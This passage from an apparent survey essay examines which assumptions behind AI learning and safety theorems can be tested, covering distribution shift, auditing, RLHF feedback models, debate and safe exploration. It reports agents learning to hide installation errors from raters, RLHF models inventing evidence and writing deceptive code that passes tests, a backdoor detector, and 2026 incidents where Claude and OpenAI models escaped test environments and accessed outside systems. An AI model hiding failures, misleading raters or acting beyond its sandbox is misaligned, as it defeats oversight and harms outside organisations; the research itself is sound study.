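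For some other classes of rules, such as convex regions (regions without dents or holes), checking the assumption takes much longer than learning under it. A known algorithm learns convex regions under the Gaussian assumption in time n^(Õ(√n/ε⁴)), but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that any pair of test and learner needs time 2^(Ω(n)), which is exponential in the dimension n. Their proof uses a huge database of points drawn from a Gaussian. Someone who receives random entries from the database can't distinguish them from fresh Gaussian points until she has seen enough to notice repeats. In many dimensions, nearly every entry sticks out from the rest, so a convex region can include or exclude each one independently, and the labels of the entries she has seen tell her nothing about the others. A test that sees too few entries to notice repeats, and that accepts real Gaussian data, will therefore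 also accept data from this database, where the learner must fail.

### When training and deployment data differ

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan assume that the model will be used on the same distribution it learned from. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extended testable learning to a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled data from where the model will be deployed. The learner must either decline or output a model whose error rate in deployment is at most ε. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it must, with high probability, output a model.

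A blood test with a single cut-off illustrates one of their methods. Suppose that in the training data every patient with a level below 4.9 is healthy and every patient above 5.1 is sick. The true cut-off lies between those levels, so the right answer is uncertain only for patients in that range. The learner counts how many of the new clinic's patients fall there, which the clinic can allow without diagnosing anyone first. If fewer than 1 per cent do, any cut-off in the range gives an error rate below 1 per cent at the clinic, however much its patients differ from the training data in other ways. If 30 per cent do, the learner declines.

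For halfspaces with many measurements, Klivans and colleagues combine this method with a check on moments. If the training data are Gaussian and some halfspace labels everyone correctly in both places, their algorithm takes time d^(O(log 1/ε)), where d is the number of measurements. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that would be about 40,000 steps if the hidden constant were 1. This is far fewer than the 10²⁰⁰ above, partly because this setting allows no wrong labels.

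These results are consistent with the impossibility theorems because the learner still assumes that one rule works in both places. To allow for exceptions, Klivans and colleagues define λ as the smallest sum of error rates in the two places that any rule in the class achieves. The guaranteed error rate then becomes O(λ) + ε, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. Nobody can measure λ without labels from the new place. If the clinic's patients look exactly like the training patients but every right answer has flipped, the learner must still accept. Every rule's two error rates then add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the guarantee places no limit on the error rate.

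Researchers have since extended testable learning to more realistic models. In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The running time is polynomial for networks with one hidden layer of a standard type, if the training data is bounded and meets a further condition on its spread, but it grows quickly for more general networks. For a broad class of networks, the exponent in their bound includes k√k × 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the number of layers. With 100 units, three layers and ε = 0.1, this comes to 40,000, so the bound is about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted to assume nothing about the deployment data, but proved that they needed some limit on how extreme the right answers there could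 be.

Assumptions about errors in the labels also need testing. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) presents the first efficient test of such assumptions, for halfspaces on Gaussian data where each label is wrong with a probability that depends on the patient but stays below one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) continues this work for halfspaces that need not pass through the origin. Goel also found a case where testing is far harder than learning. If every label is a coin toss, learning is trivial because every rule is wrong half the time, so no rule is better than another. But to certify that its rule is the best, the learner must establish that no halfspace fits the labels better than chance, which takes more than polynomial time.

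A clinic would usually rather have the model decline to make predictions for some patients than reject the whole clinic. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that the two tasks are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when the learner assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs. They start with an algorithm that can only reject whole data sets. A rejection shows that the algorithm can tell the clinic's patients from the training patients, at least slightly. They apply it repeatedly to smaller groups to build a rule that picks out the individual patients who look unlike the training patients.

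The same theorem implies that rejecting whole data sets is very hard unless the learner assumes something about the training data, because declining individual inputs was already known to be very hard, even for halfspaces. The evidence for this hardness is itself a kind of conjecture, since it rests on a learning problem that theorists have failed for decades to solve efficiently. An efficient method exists if the learner can choose inputs and get their correct answers before it sees the new data. A developer can arrange this if the artificial cases make medical sense and an expert is willing to diagnose them.

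### Who can run these tests

Anyone can generate a number and try to factor it, but only someone with the right records can test an assumption about data. A hospital can test the claimed error rate of any model it buys, because it has the model's predictions and its patients' later diagnoses. It probably can't run the algorithms for distribution shift, because they also need the labelled training data. The developer has that data, but privacy rules may prevent it from seeing the hospital's patient records.

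One company usually holds both a chatbot's model and the records of its conversations. OpenAI could check its forecasts against real conversations because these took place on its own service. Outside researchers could read the results, but they could not draw another sample to look for failures the company had missed. The company is therefore best placed to refute the claim that its model is safe, but it loses money if the claim is false. If it reports that no test has failed, outsiders have to judge how hard it looked for failures.

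Many companies let outsiders send requests to a model, but this only partly replaces access to data. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) study an auditor who wants to check whether a model has some property on at least nearly all the inputs it will receive. She can send the model any input and draw samples of real inputs. One useful property is monotonicity, which for a risk score means that worsening any one symptom never lowers the predicted risk. About √n requests are enough to check this if she knows that all combinations of n yes-or-no symptoms are equally common, but the number she needs is exponential in n if she knows nothing about how common they are.

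Chen and colleagues give the auditor a third option, which is to abstain when she finds that the symptoms are not equally common. This helps greatly with some properties. For example, the number of requests she needs to check whether the model's rule has the form "answer yes if all of these signs are present" no longer depends on n. It helps much less with monotonicity. If she has to choose her requests in advance, she still needs at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) of them, even though she only has to notice that her assumption has failed. In every case she also needs samples of the real inputs, which an outsider normally doesn't have.

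An auditor with few samples can still test an assumption if she limits the differences she looks for. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) borrows this idea from cryptography, where a generator's output counts as random if no efficient program can distinguish it from true randomness. The test checks only whether some rule from a limited class can distinguish the data from a reference distribution. It then needs only polynomially many samples, even if the class contains every program up to a fixed polynomial size, although finding a rule that exposes a difference may still take far too long. For a class of a million simple rules, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 22,000 patients are enough to estimate, within two percentage points, how often each rule applies. An assumption that passes is safe for any purpose that depends only on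 those rules.

Bun and colleagues connect this kind of testing to protocols in which a developer with plenty of data and computing power helps an auditor who has little of either and does not trust the developer. With this help, the auditor can find a good rule using fewer labelled examples than she would need alone, and she will probably notice if the developer cheats. The new protocols cover only very simple rules, such as "answer yes if the patient's age and blood pressure both fall within certain ranges", or combinations of several such ranges. The auditor also needs some examples of her own from the distribution, because a developer who supplied them all could leave out the patients on whom the model fails.

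## What is assumed about the people who give feedback

A theorem about a chatbot trained on people's judgements needs a feedback model, the assumed link between what people want and the judgements they give. Some parts of this model are as easy to test as a claimed error rate. Testing whether people's judgements match what they want is much harder, because it requires another way of finding out what they want.

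### From comparisons to a reward

The method that Christiano and colleagues used, of learning a reward function from people's preferences, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For a chatbot, raters compare two answers at a time, and the program that learns the reward function r usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

Pr[rater prefers a to b] = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

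If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. For a reward gap of 1, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-reward answer 73 per cent of the time, and for a gap of 2, 88 per cent. The program uses the raters' choices to estimate the gap. If 73 of 100 raters prefer a to b, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

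*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a theorem about what a developer can learn this way. If the formula is right and she has unlimited comparisons, the choices determine the total reward of every course of action, except for a constant added to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The theorem assumes the feedback model is right but doesn't use any hardness conjecture.

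The formula is right only if the raters meet four conditions:

1. They all judge on one scale of value.
2. Their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make the next rater's more likely.
3. Their standards stay the same throughout training.
4. They can see everything that matters about the answers they compare.

The comparisons alone can show that the first condition is false. Under the formula, odds multiply, so if raters prefer a to b by two to one and b to c by two to one, they must prefer a to c by four to one. Suppose a third of the raters rank the answers a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the last third rank them c, a, b. Two thirds prefer a to b and two thirds prefer b to c, but only one third prefer a to c. No single scale fits these choices, and a few dozen comparisons would be enough to show this.

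Errors that all raters share are much harder to find. Suppose every rater overvalues confidence, so a confident tone adds 1 to an answer's apparent reward. The odds would still multiply exactly as the formula predicts, and hiring more raters would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

A developer might hope to discover such a bias by watching what people do in many other situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching is enough. Their argument has five steps:

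1. A person's actions depend on a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns R into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes.
2. The most that anyone could learn from her behaviour is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, one possible planner produces her policy whatever the reward is.
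4. Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, but here some of the simplest are absurd. In one, she wants nothing and merely follows her policy. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs.
5. Simplicity doesn't even favour what she wants over its exact opposite.

For example, someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and choose well, or she may prefer coffee and always choose the drink she likes less. In general, an agent that picks the best action according to R behaves exactly like one that picks the worst action according to −R. Adding two minus signs turns a description of the first agent into a description of the second, so the two descriptions are about equally simple.

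Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. They prove steps 3 to 5 for any programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take few instructions. They can't prove that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but they give good reasons to expect it. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes the price she will pay, and why the change is bigger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on whose idea of rationality it used. The order of questions can change how people describe their own values, which is also a problem for the third condition above.

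Because of this ambiguity, an assistant that sees a patient skip half her pills can't tell whether she forgets them or dislikes the side effects, and she would welcome reminders only if she forgets. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function compatible with the patient's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

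Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't learn from observation alone. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data. But behaviour could not refute the assumption that people mostly choose what they prefer, because someone who always chose the opposite of what she preferred could behave the same way. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could set a public challenge for this assumption, as Naor wanted for cryptographic ones.

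Kosoy thinks behaviour is more informative than that. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she tentatively proposes scoring each possible goal by taking the length of the shortest program that achieves it as well as the agent does, then subtracting the length of the goal's description. Suppose a strong chess program is a million bits long, and no program under 900,000 bits plays as well. The goal "win at chess" might take 1,000 bits to describe, so it scores at least 899,000. The goal "make exactly the moves this program makes" takes about a million bits to describe, so it scores about zero. "Lose at chess" scores no higher, because a very short program can lose at least as often.

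This method avoids both the absurd goals and the reversed ones by assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Kosoy's proposal doesn't contradict their theorem, which is only about simplicity. The remaining disagreement is whether one general assumption of competence is enough. That assumption seems reasonable for a chess program, but nobody has shown that it would correctly distinguish a patient who forgets her pills from one who would rather not take them.

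Kosoy also conjectured that the behaviour of an ideally rational agent determines its goal, apart from harmless rescaling. She has since marked the conjecture as false in its original form, though other versions may be true. One difficulty is that two goals can differ only in what they reward after actions the agent never takes. Real people are not ideally rational, and Kosoy acknowledges that mistakes in inferring their goals might cancel out any benefit from pursuing those goals more skilfully. But she does not want to restrict the method to outward behaviour. A program that could also examine the computations in a person's brain would have evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument leaves out.

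### How wrong a feedback model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study programs that infer a reward function from behaviour. These programs usually rely on the assumption that people act perfectly, or that they make random errors of a particular kind. Data from real people differ measurably from data generated under these assumptions, and Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be exact, except perhaps in narrow domains. Unlike the conjecture that factoring is hard, which may be exactly true, a model of how people give feedback is almost certainly false, so a developer who relies on one needs to know which of its errors are harmless.

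Skalse and Abate prove a general condition under which a false model of people still leads to a good enough reward function. If the model would do so were it true, then it also does so for real people exactly when they behave as the model predicts for people with a reward function equivalent to their own. In the stricter of their two senses, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all possible policies in the same order.

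The same reasoning applies to comparisons. If raters are half as sensitive to differences as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, a true gap of 1 produces a majority of 62 per cent instead of 73, and the program estimates a gap of 0.5. The error is harmless because it halves every gap and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose instead that raters notice a clear layout as easily as the formula assumes, but are only a quarter as sensitive to security flaws in code. If avoiding a flaw is really worth 2 and a clear layout is worth 1, the learning program infers values of 0.5 and 1. A chatbot that must choose between them will now choose the clear layout.

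### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study what happens when raters can't see everything that matters. In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater reads only the log. The agent can try the installation normally, try it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a hidden failure is worse for the user than a visible one because she doesn't know she has to fix it.

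| Outcome | Real value | What the log shows | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | Success message | 4 |
| Failure, error visible | −2 | Error message | −2 |
| Failure, error hidden | −4 | Nothing | −1 |
| Installation skipped | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

The rater thinks that an empty log means a hidden failure a quarter of the time and a skipped installation otherwise, so she values it at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1. A normal attempt is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1 on average, and she judges it correctly. An attempt that hides errors is worth 0 on average, but she values it at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. If she suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, an empty log would look worse to her than an error message, and the agent would learn to install normally. Lang and colleagues trained agents with simulated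 raters in a similar example, and the agents' behavior switched at the level of suspicion that their theory predicted.

The rater's estimate of a quarter might have been accurate before training, but training makes it false because the agent learns to hide every failure, much as a bank's forecasts can change its customers' default rates. A rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled, but Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

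They also prove a general theorem for cases where what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no added randomness. Suppose the agent that looks best to raters is not the best, and the best agent does not look best to them. Then, compared with the best agent, the one that looks best causes raters to overestimate it more, sacrifices real value to stop them underestimating it, or does both. An agent that sacrifices value in this way might fill the log with details that the user would rather not read.

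A developer could try to correct for this by telling the learning program what raters believe about the things they can't see. In four simulated cases, standard RLHF always chose the wrong action. The corrected version chose the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the raters' choices did not contain enough information to determine how much they would mind the suppression.

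Lang and colleagues prove that where the choices do contain enough information, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the inferred reward. The developer therefore needs only a roughly correct account of those beliefs. But she still has to find out what the raters believe. Their beliefs may differ from person to person, and in a complicated setting they may have no beliefs about most of what they can't see.

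### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how the errors of real people change when a model learns to win approval. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after RLHF, using 250 randomly chosen questions for each task. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten. Nobody told them which version of the model had produced an answer.

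The researchers could check these verdicts because several people with no time limit had agreed on the answer to each reading question, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward functions, one from general preferences between chatbot answers and the other from judgements of answers to this kind of question.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
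|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' answers after training, although hardly any more were correct. Each reading question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would give an error rate of about 50 per cent, lower than the readers' 58.5 per cent. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

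Training can lower d, the probability that a critic exposes something false. The students caught about 70 per cent of wrong programs before RLHF and 52 per cent afterwards. If they had approved every correct program, an approval would have multiplied the odds that a program was correct by 1/0.296 ≈ 3.4 before training and by 1/0.479 ≈ 2.1 afterwards.

After RLHF, the students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the raters had not become lazier. The effect was not due to a few gullible people either, since between 71 and 90 per cent of raters did worse, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

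After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests the students thought of. Its reward was a substitute for human ratings. Students in a pilot study wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters.

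The exact figures probably don't apply to today's much larger models, or to raters with hours to spend on each answer. Later work gives some reason to doubt that helping raters solves the problem. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier experiments in which simple aids for evaluators had seemed to work. The evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge that the models lacked, and this advantage shrinks as models become more capable. People's success at judging weak models may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will judge strong ones, unlike practice at factoring short numbers, which is a better guide to factoring long ones.

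### When the same kind of judgement is the test

A developer who had only the students' verdicts would have seen approval rise by 14.3 points and concluded that her model had improved. Wen and colleagues point out that checking a few examples herself might not help, because she can be misled too. A new group of similar raters would probably report the same improvement.

Training can raise the raters' error rate even if they judge each kind of mistake as well as before. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, of which 90 are obvious and 10 are subtle, and raters catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or 83 in total. If training removes exactly the mistakes they caught, 9 obvious and 8 subtle ones remain. When the model makes these mistakes again, the raters catch only about 57 per cent of them. The training was still worthwhile here, because it removed most of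 the mistakes. Wen and colleagues' models, by contrast, made almost as many mistakes as before, and the mistakes were more convincing.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies similar reasoning to plans for AI agents to do safety research. Optimisation would concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share training data and parameters might also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. People could then combine mostly correct research into a safety assessment that is far too confident. The argument is about future systems, but Wen and colleagues' results make its first step more plausible.

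A developer could also look for evidence inside the model. Earlier researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs when its input contained a certain trigger, and a detector based on the model's internal activity identified the flawed programs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own model, where nobody had planted the misleading behaviour, and it did little better than guessing.

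### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving of AISI has proposed a way to tolerate some systematic human errors without knowing where they are. He starts from debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He describes debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation that would examine every branch of the argument. If people's answers are systematically wrong, the full computation may be unsafe, and even a perfect shortcut would not make it safe.

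*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) assumes that people wrongly answer at most a fraction ε of questions, measured under some distribution μ. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may pick any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε under μ and change people's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such change. Bob could use his changes to correct all the real mistakes, so her argument must also hold when every answer is right.

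Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can change 100 answers. Alice loses if her argument depends on a single answer, because Bob can change it. But if she needs only a majority of 201 answers, all of which support her, Bob can change 100 of them and she still wins by 101 to 100. A misconception that made people get all 201 wrong would break the assumption, because it would affect about 2 per cent of the questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a forum version of the paper on automated research, warns that existing protocols such as debate have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are correlated.

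Bob's allowance may also be too large. One commenter on Irving's post worried that only a tiny fraction of all questions might be relevant to a particular dispute. Bob could then overrule every useful answer, and Alice might be unable to win even when she was right.

Choosing μ is also difficult. Researchers might measure how often people err on the questions they normally receive, but skilled debaters could steer the judge towards very strange ones. If people are wrong about 1 per cent of ordinary questions, and the debaters ask only about that 1 per cent, every answer is wrong. Developers could instead record the questions that trained debaters ask and use those to define μ, but they would then have to assume that people are reliable on those questions.

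Bob's set of questions could be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, to decide which answers to overrule. Cliff would have to work out much of his strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving is also less sure what the method achieves when the debaters' computing power is limited. But if the developer knows μ, she can draw random questions from it and count how often Cliff overrules the answer.

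She can't count people's errors this way, because nobody knows the right answer to many of the questions. When a commenter asked how experiments could establish ε, one reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it a little. A developer who did this would learn how much human error her system can tolerate and still be useful, but not whether people make fewer errors than that.

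## What is assumed about the environment an agent acts in

Each action an agent takes can change which choices it has later. A theorem about an agent therefore needs assumptions about how the environment responds to the agent's actions, including whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

### Regret and traps

Theorists usually measure how well an agent learns by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for its environment. A regret bound limits this loss over T steps. For example, if regret is at most √T, the agent loses at most 1,000 units of reward in its first million steps, or an average of at most 0.001 units per step. This average limit falls as T grows.

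No such bound is possible if the agent's first mistake can be permanent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates this with two environments in which each step gives a reward of 0 or 1. In environment 1, action A leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and action B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In environment 2, the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and chooses A with some probability p.

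The best policy earns about T in either environment. The agent expects to lose (1 − p)T in environment 1 and pT in environment 2. These losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin makes both expected losses T/2, and no strategy has a better worst case. More computing power would not help, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to T. Most published regret bounds rely on assumptions that avoid this problem. Some theorists assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and some reset it to its starting state at regular intervals. Others compare the agent only with what the best policy could have earned from the states the agent reached. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning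 Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent stuck on zero reward forever counts as a success by that measure, since no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to learn in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

An agent may be able to test whether an action leads to a trap only by taking it, and if the action does, the agent cannot try again. A failed attempt to factor a number, by contrast, does no harm. Even an agent that has safely tried 99 of its 100 possible actions knows nothing about the last one unless it assumes that the last resembles the others.

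People know about many traps without testing them, because they have learned from other people's accidents or understand how things work. Kosoy argues that an agent needs prior knowledge of this kind. For any task that people can already do, somebody has this knowledge, and the difficulty is getting it into the agent.

### A test environment that was not sealed

Developers can let an agent make mistakes in a simulation or a closed test system, where they can undo the damage. It is then much safer to assume there are no traps, provided the agent's actions have no effects outside that system.

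In 2026 this condition failed at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, "this was not the case". (OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.)

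Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) described a fourth incident, from January. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant records, which came to light in August. The false assumption that the test systems had no internet access therefore went unnoticed for about three months in one case and seven in another, even though it was precise and easy to check.

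### A world that contains the agent

An environment without traps can still take far too long to learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game that rewards the agent only for entering the right password and otherwise sends it back to the start. If the password is 40 random binary digits, the agent needs about 550 billion attempts on average, even though the rules are short and no mistake is permanent.

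Most regret bounds also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. This assumption is false for an agent in the real world. To use a hypothesis, the agent must be able to work out what would happen if the hypothesis were true, but the real world contains the agent itself. A complete simulation would have to include the computer running it, along with everything else.

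Other agents cause a similar problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Even AIXI has this difficulty. It considers only computable worlds but is not computable itself, so it never considers a world containing a second AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a solution in which agents consult a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. But there are many possible oracles and the agents must all use the same one, so the solution in effect assumes that their designs were coordinated.

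Because the assumption is false, we need to know how much reward the agent loses as a result. Kosoy hopes for regret bounds with two terms. The first grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, as in an ordinary bound. The second is proportional to T and to the distance between the true environment and the agent's closest hypothesis. If the first term is √T and the second is 0.01 × T, then after a million steps the agent has lost at most 1,000 units because it had to learn and at most 10,000 because its hypotheses were wrong. As the agent takes more steps, the bound on the first loss shrinks per step, while the bound on the second stays at 0.01 units per step.

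Researchers have proved a result of this form only in a restricted setting, and Kosoy says this part of the theory is much less developed for agents than for classifying examples. The agent also can't measure the distance directly, because it would need to know the true environment. Wrong predictions can reveal errors only about situations it has already met. If there are traps, even a small distance may be too much. A hypothesis that is wrong about one action in a million is harmless in most games, but it could lead an agent to step off a cliff.

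Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. For example, a hypothesis could specify how traffic lights work and leave open what other drivers will do. The truth then has to fall within one of the sets, which is a much easier requirement to satisfy than an exact match. But if a set is very broad, its worst case may be so bad that the agent can guarantee very little.

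### Advisers who know where the traps are

A theorist can assume that the agent has access to someone who avoids traps, instead of assuming that there are no traps. In delegative reinforcement learning, which Kosoy analysed in 2019, the agent may hand any decision to an adviser and watch the adviser act in its place.

1. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves.
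2. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more probable ones, and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
3. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list implies that the adviser would sometimes take that action in the same situation. If so, it acts, and otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs after each step and removes hypotheses that have become very improbable.

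The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap. Anything he sometimes does is therefore safe, so the agent can identify safe actions without testing dangerous ones. In every situation, he must also have at least a small chance of taking a best action. He can otherwise be mediocre, and the agent can end up doing much better than he does.

For an agent that plans about H steps ahead, regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions as H^(1/4). If H is 100 million and all constants are 1, the agent loses an average of 1 per cent of the possible reward and delegates about 100 decisions. But the regret bound also grows at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With only 1,000 hypotheses, H would have to exceed 10¹⁸ for the bound to rule out even the worst possible performance. The theorem also requires realizability and a finite number of situations.

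*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows infinitely many hypotheses and situations that never repeat. Its agent collects its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. At each step it may defer to a mentor, and it is more likely to do so when the mentor seems able to earn much more than this worst case.

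The agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has defined for it. Suppose a certain catastrophe has never happened. One of the agent's models matches the true world until the catastrophe and then predicts zero reward forever. No earlier observation can count against this model relative to the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it in its collection of models. Any action that causes the catastrophe is then worthless in the worst case, so the agent either finds a better action or defers to the mentor.

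Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the catastrophe is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial weight of the model that predicts zero reward. If w is one in 100,000, a bound of 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999.

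The designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe himself, but they don't have to rely on him to recognise danger in the agent's plans, which Cohen and Hutter consider risky. This removes one difficulty of human feedback, since a mentor who demonstrates what to do doesn't have to judge persuasive output. The guarantee still requires the agent's models to include one of the true world, and the agent is far too slow to run unless those models are very simple.

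Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and they do not use a list of possible worlds. Formally, copying the mentor's action from situation x′ when in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because a low average risk is not enough. A 1 per cent risk on each of 1,000 steps leaves a 0.004 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on all of them.

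They found that a safe mentor and this assumption about similarity are not enough in general. In the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under standard conditions on the inputs, the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to be learned in settings where mistakes are harmless.

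The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many states and irreversible changes. Its regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and constants of 1, the bound on average regret per step falls to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ steps. The description must also capture what makes a situation dangerous, because two mushrooms can look almost identical even though one is deadly.

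These theorems replace a false assumption about the whole world with a possibly true one about an adviser. The new assumption is also easier to test, up to a point. If a surgeon has performed 3,000 comparable operations without a fatal mistake, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one fatal mistake per thousand operations. At that rate, an agent that delegated 100 operations to her would still face about a 10 per cent chance of at least one fatal mistake. Since the agent asks for help mainly in unfamiliar situations, her record on ordinary operations may also be a poor guide to how she would perform in them.

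### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers write their assumptions about the environment into an explicit mathematical model. This world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the model or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

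They grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody understands |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, which people can test against scientific models |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
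| 4 | Models formally proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the proof covers every possible world |

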